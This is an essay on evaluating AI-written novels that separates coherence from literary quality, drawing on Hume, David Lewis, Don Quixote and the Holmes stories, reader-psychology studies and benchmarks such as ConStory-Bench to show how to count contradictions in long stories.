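# Evaluating AI fiction: how to measure coherence separately from literary quality

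## What coherence and literary quality mean, and how they come apart

Language models can now write novel-length fiction. Evaluating it means judging how good it is in a way that other people can check and repeat. This involves two properties that readers tend to confuse. Coherence is, roughly, whether the parts of the story fit together, and literary quality is how good the text is as writing. A long story can have a lot of one and very little of the other.

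An evaluator asked whether a generated novel of 100,000 words holds together needs definitions narrow enough to exclude remarks such as "I couldn't put it down" and "the prose is flat", because neither answers that question.

### From the sentence to the book

At the smallest scale, a text is held together by links between one sentence and the next, which linguists call cohesion. In "Mara locked the bakery at six. Then she cycled home along the canal," the words "then" and "she" tie the second sentence to the first. A text can have smooth links on every page and still be incoherent as a story.

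A text is consistent if it has no unintended contradictions. These two sentences are inconsistent: "Mara has never been on a bicycle. She cycles home along the canal every evening." They connect as smoothly as before, but they cannot both be true. In a novel they might be two hundred pages apart, with nothing wrong in the text around either one.

Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, give a formal version. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a set of statements that are true in the world of a story $f$. A statement $\phi_e$ in that set is a continuity error if the rest of the set implies that it is false:

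$$\text{isTrue}(f, \mathcal{F} \setminus \{\phi_e\}) \implies \text{isTrue}(f, \neg\phi_e)$$

Taken literally, this covers only what follows from the text's explicit statements, but many real contradictions also depend on background knowledge. For example, neither sentence about Mara mentions that cycling involves being on a bicycle. So Sclar and colleagues also include beliefs that readers bring to the story, provided those beliefs hold in the story's world.

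Under this definition, both sentences about Mara are errors because each contradicts the other, and logic alone doesn't show which one the writer got wrong. It is simpler to count contradictions as pairs of passages in one text that cannot both be true in its story world, so that the two sentences about Mara's bicycle count as one contradiction.

Coherence requires more than consistency. In a coherent book, events also follow from causes, and plot threads return or reach an end. Suppose Mara finds a stranger's passport in the flour bin in chapter 2, then sells the bakery and moves to the coast in chapter 30. If the passport never comes up again, no passage contradicts any other, but a reader could still fairly complain that it was dropped. A count of contradictions measures consistency, which is only part of coherence. To judge whether a 100,000-word book is coherent, an evaluator also has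 to look at causes and loose threads.

### Good writing, and writing that people like

Literary quality covers prose, character, originality and effect, as competent readers judge them. One version of a scene about a bakery closing reads, "Mara was very sad that evening. She felt that a chapter of her life was over." Another reads, "Mara swept the floor twice. There had been no flour on it since Tuesday." Both are cohesive and consistent. Most people who read a lot of fiction would probably prefer the second, and a list of facts about the bakery would not explain why.

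Liking a book is also different from thinking it good. A reader can love a book they think is badly written, or admire one they never want to open again. The classic discussion is *Of the Standard of Taste*, an essay by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Hume starts from the view that every feeling about a work is right, because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, whereas an opinion about a matter of fact can be wrong. He thinks this view is partly right but incomplete. He says that anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a seventeenth-century translator of Homer, level with Milton would look as foolish as someone who thought a molehill was as high as the peak of Tenerife.

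Some differences of taste remain even among good judges, and Hume calls these innocent. A reader's favourite may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. One reader notices blemishes easily, while another "pardons twenty absurdities and defects for one elevated or pathetic stroke". The second reader's enthusiasm is a poor measure of coherence because it carries almost no information about how many absurdities the book contains. Many other readers never notice the absurdities at all.

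Hume would rely on the joint verdict of critics who have good sense, delicate feeling, practice, a wide range of comparison and no prejudice. He admits that such people are rare and hard to tell from pretenders. His own record is mixed. He ranks Milton above Ogilby, but in the same sentence he ranks Addison above Bunyan, and few critics today would agree with him about Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress*.

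A story Hume borrows from *Don Quixote* helps explain the difference between measuring coherence and measuring literary quality. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a large cask. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. A contradiction in a piece of fiction is like the key, because an evaluator who finds one can usually settle the matter by showing the two passages side by side. Judgments of literary quality have no such proof. Hume thought the kinsmen's palates would have been just as good if nobody had emptied the cask, but that this would have been much harder to prove.

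### Four kinds of book

If coherence and quality are separate properties, there should be real books in every combination.

| | Good | Not good |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherent** | *Pride and Prejudice* | Ogilby's English *Odyssey* |
| **Not fully coherent** | *Don Quixote*, Part One, first edition; the Sherlock Holmes stories, taken as one text | *Atlanta Nights* |

*Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* (Elkins, 2026) uses *Pride and Prejudice* to illustrate "narrative causation", a plot logic in which events surprise the reader when they happen and look inevitable afterwards. Darcy's letter surprises the reader by revealing that Elizabeth Bennet has misjudged him. Looking back, the reader sees that Austen had already planted clues, such as the evasiveness of Wickham, who had turned Elizabeth against Darcy.

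As a translator, Ogilby got the plot of the *Odyssey* ready-made, so his English version holds together for the same reasons the Greek does. He supplied the verse, and Hume thought little of its elegance. Machine-written books can also be coherent without being well written. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can keep up a coherent structure over a long text while its prose still feels synthetic. They work for a company that trains fiction models, so they have a product to recommend, but the distinction does not depend on how well the product works.

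Dr Watson's war wound is the famous example of inconsistency in good fiction. In *A Study in Scarlet*, a bullet from a jezail, a long Afghan musket, hits Watson in the shoulder at the battle of Maiwand. In *The Sign of the Four*, he sits nursing a leg that a jezail bullet went through. These accounts contradict each other only if Watson had a single wound. The philosopher David Lewis holds that he did, "despite the discrepancy over its location", in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983). The contradiction also depends on treating the Holmes stories as a single text, so an evaluator has to decide whether to assess each book separately or the series as a whole before counting inconsistencies. The same is true of a generated series.

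Lewis asked how anything can be true in a story that contradicts itself, since in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. He prefers to divide the inconsistent fiction into consistent fragments and call a statement true in the story if it is true in at least one of them. It is then true that Watson's wound was in the shoulder, and true that it was in the leg, but not true that he was wounded in both places. Each fragment reads well by itself, so someone who checks a novel one chapter at a time, with no memory of the others, can pass every chapter and miss the contradiction.

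*Don Quixote* contains a messier but better-documented case. In the first edition, printed in Madrid in the autumn of 1604, Sancho's donkey disappears and later reappears without explanation. Rico's *Historia del texto*, a history of the novel's early printings, traces the repairs. For the second edition of 1605, Cervantes wrote two new passages, totaling nearly eighty lines, to account for the donkey, but he put the first in chapter 23, where it fixed nothing. Rico takes this as proof that Cervantes did not reread his book line by line. A corrector working on the 1608 edition fixed some of the remaining errors. In the sequel, *Volume II (1615)*, Sancho answers the people who wanted to know who stole his donkey, how, and when.

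In 2004, a group of science-fiction and fantasy writers put together *Atlanta Nights*, a deliberately bad novel, to find out whether a particular publisher would accept anything at all. Characters die and come back without comment, and one chapter appears twice.

The table simplifies by using a yes or a no where a real measurement would give a number. A single continuity error about a donkey does not make *Don Quixote* an incoherent novel. But the table does show that neither property guarantees the other.

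### Harder cases

The definitions are easy to apply to the bakery example, but fiction also uses more sophisticated techniques, some of which look like errors to anyone who checks statements mechanically.

An unreliable narrator can contradict the facts of a story without making the story incoherent, as long as the story presents the claim as the narrator's and not as fact. Lewis discusses a song in which a stockman called Ugly Dave boasts of his riding, whipping and shearing until he is "duke of every blasted thing". He is plainly lying. In the world of the song, Dave does make the boast, and the boast is false, which is consistent.

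This excuse could cover almost any inconsistency. Watson narrates most of the Holmes stories, so a reader could always decide that he is unreliable about his own leg, and Holmes enthusiasts have been explaining away anomalies like this one for more than a century. A sensible limit is to accept the excuse only when the text gives an independent reason to doubt the narrator. The narrator's unreliability also has to be consistent. *A long-novel coordinate system, used in reverse*, an essay by an engineering student, says that the writer must keep what happened separate from what the narrator believes happened. In generated novels, according to the essay, the narrator may suddenly know something they should not, or a bias may fade out and return for no reason in the story. This is one reader's impression, not data, but it describes the right kind of error to look for.

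Dream logic is less of a problem for coherence than it seems, because a story is judged by its own rules. In *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, a cat vanishes and leaves its grin behind. This is impossible, but it isn't an error, because the story doesn't follow ordinary physics. Readers of Isaac Asimov's *The End of Eternity* accept its time travel, but Lewis believes the novel becomes inconsistent because its conception of time travel changes part way through.

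A twist can overturn much of what the reader believed without making the story incoherent. The philosophers Badura and Berto treat truth in fiction as a form of belief revision inside a game of make-believe, which is a helpful way to think about twists. In Pride and Prejudice, Darcy's letter makes Elizabeth stop believing Wickham's account of his quarrel with Darcy. The letter doesn't contradict the earlier pages, because they establish only that Wickham gave her that account. If the narrator had stated Wickham's version as fact, the letter would have created a contradiction. The evaluator therefore has to judge earlier pages in light of the ending. A checker that reads forward and reports every reversal as an error will penalise books for planned twists.

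The definition of coherence only partly fits experimental novels without a plot. Virginia Woolf's *The Waves* consists largely of six voices speaking in turn, with few events that need causes and few plot threads to resolve. Consistency still applies, since a speaker's childhood should not change without reason. The rest of the coherence measure barely applies, so it should be marked "not applicable" rather than given a low score. Such a book may hold together through its images and rhythms, but under the definitions used here that belongs to literary quality. Some readers will find this division artificial, and for this kind of novel they have a point.

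### Intended contradictions

All of these cases rest on the rule that only unintended contradictions count. "Intended" here means intended as part of the story, as something that a reader could notice and make use of. Ugly Dave's boasting passes that test. A contradiction that somebody inserted as a prank or a trap fails it, and so counts even though it was deliberate. Examples are the characters who rise from the dead in *Atlanta Nights* and an error that a researcher plants in a story to see whether a checker can find it.

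Human authors often leave evidence of whether an inconsistency was intended. Cervantes tried to fix the disappearance of Sancho's donkey in *Don Quixote* within months, so we know he didn't intend it. But it isn't always clear who made a mistake. Rico suggests that some of the book's most visible anomalies go back to a manuscript full of insertions and cross-references, which compositors could easily misread, so the fault may lie with Cervantes or with the printers. Either way, they count as inconsistencies.

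A generated novel usually comes without letters, interviews or a second edition, and looking inside the model helps only a little. Elkins describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which a model writing rhyming couplets selected candidate rhyme words before it began a line, then wrote towards them. When the researchers suppressed the chosen word, the model wrote the line towards a different one. This is planning, but as Elkins notes, it covers a line or two of verse, while a contradiction in a novel can span thirty chapters.

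Written plans are a more promising way to tell deliberate inconsistencies from mistakes. Zierstek and colleagues train a model to expand a prompt into a summary of the book, then into chapter and scene plans, and then into prose. If the scene plan for chapter 12 has the narrator lying about the fire, the false account in that chapter is probably deliberate. If the plan gives a character brown eyes and the prose gives her green ones, the change is probably a slip. Plans are not conclusive evidence, because they can contain mistakes too, and the company lists better adherence to its plans as something it still has to work on.

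If the evaluator has the prompt, it can also help show whether a discrepancy is deliberate. Someone who asked for an unreliable narrator should expect discrepancies. Zierstek and colleagues argue that developers train general-purpose assistants to be honest and direct, which works against deception and unreliable narration in their fiction. If they are right, a discrepancy that the prompt didn't call for is more likely to be a mistake in an assistant's novel than in a literary novel by a human. This argument is based on how companies train the models, and a count of actual discrepancies could show that it is wrong.

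If none of this settles a case, the evaluator can check whether a character remarks on the discrepancy or whether anything later in the plot depends on it. If the case is still unclear, it is best to record it as doubtful and report the total as a range, such as "between nine and twelve contradictions."

### Is coherence not simply part of quality?

An old objection to separating coherence from literary quality is that coherence is part of quality. The twentieth-century philosopher Monroe Beardsley listed unity among the grounds of aesthetic value, and Hume held a similar view. Hume wrote that the parts correspond to one another in the nobler works of genius, and that a critic must be able to compare them to perceive "the consistence and uniformity of the whole". He also thought characters should reason and act in keeping with who they are. On this view, a novel that contradicts itself is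 worse to that extent, and a measure that ignores coherence does not measure literary quality.

Coherence is part of literary quality, but it can still be measured separately, just as a teacher can count the spelling mistakes in a school essay even though spelling is part of how good the essay is. Other strengths can also outweigh weak coherence. Hume's example is the Italian poet Ariosto, whose "want of coherence in his stories" reduces the reader's satisfaction but doesn't destroy it, because his expression is forceful and clear and his inventions are varied.

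Hume sharpens the objection by conceding that if the supposed faults are what please people, they cannot be faults. If some readers love a serial because it rambles, the evaluator should report a low coherence score and a high quality score, and let others decide whether the rambling matters. An evaluator who treated coherence as part of quality from the start could not describe the serial as both incoherent and good.

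A contradiction does more damage when the plot depends on the facts it changes. No well-known Holmes plot depends on where Watson was wounded. A murder mystery is damaged much more if the killer's alibi changes between chapters, because the surprise that Elkins describes cannot look inevitable afterwards if the facts behind it have changed. Sclar and colleagues mention the narrative theorist Marie-Laure Ryan's distinction between harmless plot holes and unbridgeable ones that damage the plot, although their own benchmark treats both alike. When judging a whole novel, it makes sense to record the severity of each contradiction as well as the count, so that three slips about eye colour do not look worse than one changed alibi.

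### When a test measures what its name promises

A test is valid if it measures the property it is named after and not another. A coherence score that rises when only the prose gets prettier is not valid, even if ten raters agree on it and give the same score a month later. Their agreement shows that the test is reliable, meaning that it gives stable results, but they may all be rating the prose instead of the coherence.

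Evaluators can check whether a coherence test also measures style by changing one property while holding the other constant. For example, they could score the 1604 text of *Don Quixote* and a copy in which an editor has fully repaired the inconsistency about Sancho's donkey. The repaired copy should score slightly higher for coherence, because almost everything else is the same. Someone could then retell that copy in flat, clumsy sentences while keeping every event and fact. The quality score should fall sharply and the coherence score should stay the same. If the coherence score also falls, the test has been measuring style as well.

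Because coherence is one part of literary quality, a sound measure of quality may drop somewhat when contradictions are added to a story, and it should drop a good deal when they wreck the plot. A coherence measure, however, should not change with the quality of the prose.

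## Why liking a book does not show that it is coherent

Ratings tend to rise when the prose gets better, so they are not a valid measure of coherence, though people often treat them as one. For example, if two hundred readers finish a generated novel of 100,000 words and most of them love it, people may assume that the book is coherent because otherwise somebody would have complained.

Concluding that a book is coherent because readers like it depends on three assumptions. Readers have to notice contradictions. They have to keep noticing them when the story absorbs them, because absorbed readers probably give many of the high ratings. And the contradictions they notice have to make them like the book less. Researchers have collected evidence on each assumption, although mostly with texts much shorter than a novel.

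### Two novelists look for a thousand errors

The most direct test of whether readers notice contradictions is in *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the consistency benchmark ConStory-Bench. For this test, a Qwen language model wrote 200 stories containing 1,000 planted errors, 200 in each of five categories. In the factual category, an error might be a character's eyes changing colour between chapters.

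Two professional web novelists then independently searched the stories for errors. After studying the list of error types, they read each story and, for every error they found, wrote down the two conflicting passages, the type of error and a short explanation. An automated checker built on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, searched the same stories.

| Type of error (200 planted of each) | Found by the novelists, on average | Found by the checker |
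|---|---|---|
| Characterisation | 48.5 | 121 |
| Timeline and plot | 40.5 | 120 |
| Rules of the story's world | 18 | 114 |
| Narrative and style | 18 | 70 |
| Factual details | 13.5 | 125 |
| **All 1,000** | **138.5** | **550** |

The checker found 550 of the 1,000 planted errors, a recall of 0.55. It reported 622 errors in total, so its precision was 0.884. The novelists' average recall in the paper's table is 13.9%, with a precision of 0.66, but Li and colleagues say in the text that the human experts found 171 errors, or 17.1%. That may be the better novelist's score, in which case the other found 106.

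The novelists did worst on factual details such as names, ages and physical appearance, finding about one error in fifteen. These contradictions are the easiest to prove once someone compares the two passages.

Suppose a novel has ten contradictions and a reader has a 13.9% chance of noticing each one, independently of the others. The chance of missing all ten is

$$(1 - 0.139)^{10} \approx 0.22$$

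At the 13.9% detection rate, about 22% of readers would finish the book without noticing any of its ten contradictions, and another 36% would notice exactly one. At the higher rate of 17.1%, 15% would miss all ten. If the novel had only three contradictions, 64% of readers would miss them all at the 13.9% rate.

The assumption of independence probably makes readers look better at catching contradictions than they are, because some people are much more careful than others. If half of all readers caught each contradiction with a probability of 27.8% and the other half never caught any, the average would still be 13.9%, but 52% of readers would miss all ten.

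### How far to trust the 13.9%

The novelists earned $1 per story and finished all 200 within two days. In ten-hour days, that leaves six minutes per story, including the time to write up errors. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through 1,500 words in six minutes. The benchmark's ordinary prompts ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, so if the test stories were anywhere near that long, the novelists must have skimmed them. An editor who had a week and took notes would surely find many more errors.

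The answer key may also contain mistakes. A model wrote the errors, and Li and colleagues treated all 1,000 as real. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov also used models to plant errors in stories, but then asked people whether each error was legitimate. People accepted only about 70% of them, even though an automatic filter had already removed many bad ones. If only 700 of the 1,000 errors in the ConStory-Bench test were real, and those 700 included every planted error that the novelists and the checker found, the novelists' recall would rise to 19.8% and the checker's to 78.6%.

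The model may also have made mistakes it was not asked to make. If a novelist correctly reported one, the scoring would count it as a false alarm, so the precision figures may be too low for both the humans and the checker.

Another problem is that the narrative and style category includes shifts of tone, which are not contradictions as defined here. Without that category, the novelists' recall is 15.1% and the checker's is 60%.

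Even with any of these corrections, the novelists found far fewer than half of the errors. But 13.9% is not a good estimate of the share that ordinary readers would find. Ordinary readers have more time because they don't have to finish a hundred stories a day, but they have no list of error types and aren't looking for errors. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

People do much better with very short stories. Ahuja and colleagues had nine undergraduate English majors judge 50 stories from a collection in which half the stories have a planted error and the average length is 731 words. The students correctly judged whether a story contained an error 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they also had to point to the conflicting passages, they scored 68%, while someone who always answered "no error" would get 50%. Most of their mistakes came from overlooking details,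 and few came from bad reasoning. A 100,000-word novel is more than a hundred times as long as these stories.

Checkers have improved since the ConStory-Bench test. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 120 planted contradictions, some of them about 101,000 words apart. The model reported 119 of them under the right category. But the errors were explicit and conspicuous, and the model also wrongly flagged 25% of the control pairs, which had no contradictions. Even so, few people could find as large a share of the contradictions from memory after reading a whole novel once.

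### Absorbed readers

Readers who love a book have often been absorbed in it, a state psychologists call transportation. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, describe it as a combination of attention, imagery and feeling, all focused on the story. They measured it with a 15-item questionnaire, asking readers, for instance, whether their minds had wandered and whether they had wanted to learn how the story ended.

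In one experiment, 69 undergraduates read "Murder at the Mall", a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. The students then went back over the text and circled "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. The more absorbed half circled 4.13 false notes on average, compared with 10.52 for the less absorbed half.

The absorbed students found the least wrong with the story and felt more warmly towards its main characters. They had not simply read carelessly, because they remembered the facts of the story as well as the others did.

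Green and Brock planted no errors, so nobody knows how many false notes there were to find. The absorbed readers' four circles might be closer to the correct number than the other group's ten. Individual students also circled anywhere from 0 to 48, which suggests that they had very different ideas of what counted as a false note.

Second, the cause could run the other way, with implausible details keeping some readers from becoming absorbed. That would partly support inferring coherence from liking, because false notes would then reduce enjoyment. Green and Brock gave the students different instructions to try to change how absorbed they were, but this had little effect, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

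One group of students had instructions to look for words that would be too hard for a fourth grader. Several of them said afterwards that they had tried but got caught up in the story. People who are asked to enjoy a novel and check it for errors at the same time may have the same problem.

### Knowing the truth and missing the error

People can also miss errors when they know the relevant facts. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", although many of them know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion.

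*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports four experiments on the illusion, with a total of 914 participants. Each person answered 40 questions, 20 of them distorted in this way. The instructions warned that some questions might be unanswerable, and every question had an option for saying so. In the first experiment, participants still answered 49% of the distorted questions as if nothing was wrong with them. The second experiment also tested whether participants knew the underlying facts, and the rate was 52% for the questions where they did.

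In the third experiment, a financial incentive reduced errors slightly. Some participants could earn up to €12 for correct answers and lost money for wrong ones. They fell for an average of 8.1 of the 20 distorted questions, compared with 9.6 among participants with no money at stake.

The illusion occurs only when the false detail is a plausible substitute. Speckmann and Unkelbach describe the original 1981 study by Erickson and Mattson, in which the illusion disappeared when the question named Nixon instead of Moses. Many contradictions in fiction involve plausible substitutes. For example, a novel might say that Mara's older brother lent her the money for the bakery, then have her thank her younger brother for it two hundred pages later. Both versions fit the general idea of a loan from a brother.

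The Moses illusion involves trivia questions about facts people have known for years, while a reader of a novel has to remember details they may have read only once. That should make errors in a novel harder to catch, but readers may also pay more attention to a character they care about than to a trivia question.

### Readers slow down at a cheeseburger

Some of the best evidence that readers notice inconsistencies comes from studies of reading times. In 1993, the psychologists Albrecht and O'Brien measured how long people spent on particular sentences in short passages. Richter and Singer (2017) describe the best-known example, in which Mary orders a cheeseburger after the text has said that she is a vegetarian. People took longer to read the cheeseburger sentence when it conflicted with what they had read about Mary, even if that was several sentences earlier.

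This suggests that readers check a story for consistency to some extent without being asked. It fits with the other findings if readers can notice a problem to different degrees. A reader can hesitate over the cheeseburger, decide that Mary must have given up being a vegetarian, and read on. An hour later they may not remember that anything seemed odd, and the delay recorded in the timing data might never affect their rating of the story.

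Contradictions are also easier to notice in these experiments than in a novel. The passages are short, and a character ordering a cheeseburger is an obvious reminder that the character is a vegetarian. In a novel, a window might face east in chapter 2 and west in chapter 30, with nothing in the later chapter to remind the reader of the earlier one. Readers also slow down less at a contradiction when they have to keep other information in mind, as they do when following a long plot.

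Li and colleagues measured how far apart the two halves of a contradiction were in the stories that models wrote for their benchmark. The average gap was between 23% and 31% of the story's length for six of the seven types of error for which they give averages. At the same proportions in a 100,000-word novel, the conflicting passages would be roughly 23,000 to 31,000 words apart, and many readers would have taken a break from reading at least once in between.

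### What ratings depend on

Even a reader who notices a contradiction may not mind it. Hume's reader who forgives twenty absurdities for one moving passage would still rate the book highly. We could infer coherence from liking only if contradictions affected ratings strongly and in roughly the same way for most readers.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, studied which features of a text predict what different readers prefer. They combined five existing datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 annotators, and measured 17 features of each story, including sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in emotional tone. Their starting point was a simple model of how a reader $j$ values a text $x_i$:

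$$U_j(x_i) = \sum_{f=1}^{17} w_{jf}\, x_{if}$$

Here $x_{if}$ is the amount of feature $f$ in text $i$, and $w_{jf}$ is how much reader $j$ cares about that feature. To estimate what each reader cared about, they trained a separate statistical model for each reader to predict which of two texts that reader had rated higher. They used a more flexible model than the weighted sum because it made better predictions.

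Readers gave the features different importance, and they fell into two broad groups, one mostly general readers and the other mostly experts. So two people can agree on everything in a story and still rate it differently.

Contradictions were not among the 17 features, but the formula shows what would happen if they were. A reader might take off one point for every three contradictions and add up to five points for a gripping plot. A novel with nine contradictions that earned all five plot points would then score two, while a dull novel with no contradictions would score zero. Someone who saw only the totals would wrongly pick the gripping novel as the more consistent one.

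Some of the 17 features have "coherence" in their names, which could mislead people. One of them, local coherence, is the average similarity in meaning between neighbouring sentences, as computed by a language model. The stories that experts preferred tended to score lower on it. In one dataset, the experts strongly preferred synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron, which averaged 0.324, to those by GPT-4, which averaged 0.476.

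This does not show that experts like books that contradict themselves, because none of the coherence features detects contradictions. The two contradictory sentences about Mara's bicycle would probably score well for local coherence, because both are about Mara and cycling. The other features measure whether the same people and things keep coming up, and whether different parts of the text are about similar topics.

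The study has other limits as evidence about novels. The texts are all short, and some are film synopses of about 80 words, which leaves little room for a character to forget anything. The preference scores also measure more than enjoyment. For most of the datasets, Marco and colleagues added up all the ratings a reader gave a text, and in some datasets these included a rating for coherence. They also note that their data is observational, so it can't show that changing a feature would change what readers prefer.

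The study shows that readers differ in what they respond to, so it is risky to treat a rating as if it depended mainly on one property. It doesn't rule out that contradictions affect how much readers like a book.

### Disliking a book does not show that it is incoherent

Disliking a book does not show that it is incoherent, either. A perfectly consistent novel can have flat prose or an unpleasant narrator, and it can get low ratings for reasons unrelated to the text. One of the datasets that Marco and colleagues used comes from an experiment in which business students rated film synopses lower when they knew that an AI had written them. That knowledge doesn't affect whether a synopsis is coherent. A novel correctly labeled as AI-generated may get lower ratings for the same reason.

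Specific complaints are better evidence than a low rating, but they also depend on the reader. All the students in Green and Brock's experiment read the same story, yet the less absorbed half circled more than twice as many false notes. The text can't explain that difference, so an evaluator still has to check each complaint against the passages it refers to.

### How much one reader's liking is worth

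Serious incoherence does spoil a book, so a novel that hundreds of people have finished and enjoyed is probably not nonsense. If a detective dies in chapter 9 and interviews a suspect in chapter 10 without explanation, most readers will notice and many will stop reading. For a similar reason, when Ahuja and colleagues planted their errors, they avoided altering the facts most central to a plot, because that would have turned the story into nonsense.

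Bayes' rule shows how much liking can tell us about less extreme cases. Let $C$ mean that a book is coherent and $L$ mean that a reader likes it. Then

$$P(C \mid L) = \frac{P(L \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(L \mid C)\,P(C) + P(L \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C)}$$

Suppose that 60% of readers like a typical coherent book and 50% like a typical incoherent one, and that the evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the book is coherent. These numbers are invented, but they describe a world in which coherence does matter to readers. If one reader likes the book, the probability that it is coherent becomes

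$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.55$$

One reader's liking moves the evaluator from 50% to about 55%. If the reader dislikes the book, the probability falls to about 44%.

The result is very different for the dead detective. If only 5% of readers would like a book that badly broken, learning that one reader liked a book raises the probability that it is coherent rather than broken from 50% to 92%. So liking is good evidence that a book isn't badly broken, but weak evidence about whether it has ten contradictions that most readers would miss or forgive.

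Collecting more ratings seems to help. With the original numbers, the probability that the book is coherent rises to 60% if 12 out of 20 readers like it, and to 88% if 60 out of 100 do.

But this works only if the evaluator has the right percentages for this book, and those percentages depend on much more than coherence. Suppose the novel is incoherent but so well written that 60% of readers like it. After 100 ratings, the evaluator would be 88% sure that it was coherent. If the novel were instead coherent but dull, and only 50% of readers liked it, the evaluator would give it an 11% chance of being coherent. With more ratings, the evaluator would become more confident in both mistakes.

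To correct for this, the evaluator would need to know how much readers like equally well-written books with and without contradictions. That requires a way to tell which books have contradictions without relying on whether people liked them.

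## How to count contradictions in a long story

To find the contradictions in a novel, an evaluator has to list what the text establishes and then search for one type of error at a time. For each contradiction, the evaluator quotes the two conflicting passages and explains why they conflict. A person then checks every pair.

The main published example of this approach for generated fiction is ConStory-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues. It has 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Li and colleagues took stories and writing requests from seven public collections and used o4-mini to turn them into four types of prompt. Of the 2,000 prompts, 751 give only a premise, such as a dog who has to give up table scraps because of chronic pancreatitis. The rest give an opening to continue (432), an outline to expand (422) or a beginning and an ending to connect (395). An automated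 checker then searches the finished stories for errors.

### List what the story establishes

The ConStory checker searches for conflicts without first building a ledger of the story's facts. For a whole novel, it helps to start with one that lists the characters (with their ages, looks and relationships), the dates, the places and distances, and the rules of the story's world. Each entry needs an exact quotation, a chapter number and the period of the story for which it holds. If Mara sells her bakery in chapter 30 and the ledger doesn't record when her ownership ends, the sale will look like a contradiction.

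Exact quotations matter because paraphrases can change details. Wan and Chen tested a writing method in which a model rewrote its summary of the story after every chapter. In one 100,000-word story, a character named Dr Vale says in chapter 13 that she was born in 1961. The summary later described her as "born approximately 1963", and near the end of the book she gives her birthday as 6 February 1963. An evaluator who relied on that summary would compare the ending with the wrong date and miss the contradiction.

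The hardest part of keeping the ledger is tracking what each character knows. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), which describes a memory system for models that write fiction, gives the example of Leo, who leaves a key in a desk drawer. While he is away, another character moves it into a hollow book. Leo should still look in the drawer when he returns, because he doesn't know the key has moved. But if the ledger records only where the key is, that scene looks like a mistake, and a scene in which he walks straight to the book looks fine. The system therefore stores the facts of the world separately from each character's beliefs, and records how each character came to know something.

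### Search for one class of error at a time

Comparing every sentence with every other sentence quickly becomes impractical. At 15 words per sentence, a 10,000-word story has about 670 sentences and more than 220,000 pairs. A novel ten times as long has about 22 million pairs.

Comparing sentences in isolation also works badly. In their study of plot holes, Ahuja and colleagues used a small model trained to recognise when one sentence contradicts another as a baseline. It scored 0.04 on a test of locating errors, where always answering "no error" would have scored 0.50. Sentences that seem to contradict each other in isolation are often compatible in context. For example, a character can be starving on Monday and full on Tuesday.

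ConStory-Bench narrows the search by giving the checker a separate prompt for each of five classes of error, which together contain 19 subtypes. The middle column of the table lists the subtypes that normally involve two passages that cannot both be true. The benchmark doesn't make this distinction.

| Class | Contradictions | Other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Factual details | Appearance, names, quantities | |
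| Timeline and plot | Dates, durations, being in two places at once | Effects without causes, broken causal logic, abandoned plot elements |
| Characterisation | Memory, knowledge, unexplained changes in skill | Forgotten abilities |
| Rules of the story's world | Core rules, social norms, geography | |
| Narrative and style | | Shifts in perspective, tone and style |

The prompts list the contradictions the checker has to look for. Those involving durations include journeys that take different lengths of time in different parts of the story and characters whose ages don't fit the years that have passed.

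An evaluator who wants to measure consistency should leave errors of style out of the total. Li and colleagues' data supports this, since errors of style had almost no correlation with any other class. By contrast, stories with errors in factual details were somewhat more likely to also have errors in characterisation (a correlation of 0.30) and in the rules of the world (0.26).

### One contradiction in four stages

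The checker works in four stages, which are easiest to follow with one of the benchmark's own examples, a story about twins.

In the first stage, extraction, the checker uses a prompt for factual details to find physical features that the text describes in different ways. It pulls out a sentence from paragraph 6 about Dorian, "his blue eyes blazing with barely restrained fury", and one from paragraph 17 in which Kael looks at his twin, "their matching emerald eyes locked in a silent battle of wills".

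In the second stage, the checker compares the extracted passages two at a time and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. Dorian's eyes are blue in one passage and emerald in the other, so it labels this pair contradictory.

In the third stage, the checker builds what Li and colleagues call an evidence chain. It contains the reason for the verdict, both quotations with their positions in the text, and a conclusion, which here is "appearance mismatch". In the fourth stage, the checker saves this as a structured record that other software can read. Readers can check the result against paragraphs 6 and 17 of the story.

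### Have a person confirm it

Somebody should check the quotations against the story, because quotations can mislead. Neither passage about the eyes says that Dorian is Kael's twin, so the person checking has to find that elsewhere. They also have to make sure that nothing in the ten paragraphs between the two passages, such as a spell, changes the colour of his eyes.

Some statements contradict each other only in light of a third fact. In another example from the benchmark, a box is labeled "Donations - 1983", and Caroline hears that her grandmother donated the contents when somebody was in middle school. These conflict only if that person was in middle school in some other year. The checker's explanation gives the late 1970s, but that date isn't in either quotation. The record should include the passage that establishes when the person was in middle school.

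Two of the five examples that Li and colleagues chose to show the checker working may be false alarms. In one, a hitchhiker says he has been on the road "since I was twenty-one, a full decade before the millennium turned", and later says he has been doing it for about six years. The checker read the first statement as a claim to ten years of hitchhiking. But it gives a starting date, around 1990, and if the conversation takes place in 1996, both statements are true. In the other, the narrator lives beneath the ruins of an opera house and then describes a night when the opera house was full of life, but he may be remembering a night before it fell into ruin.

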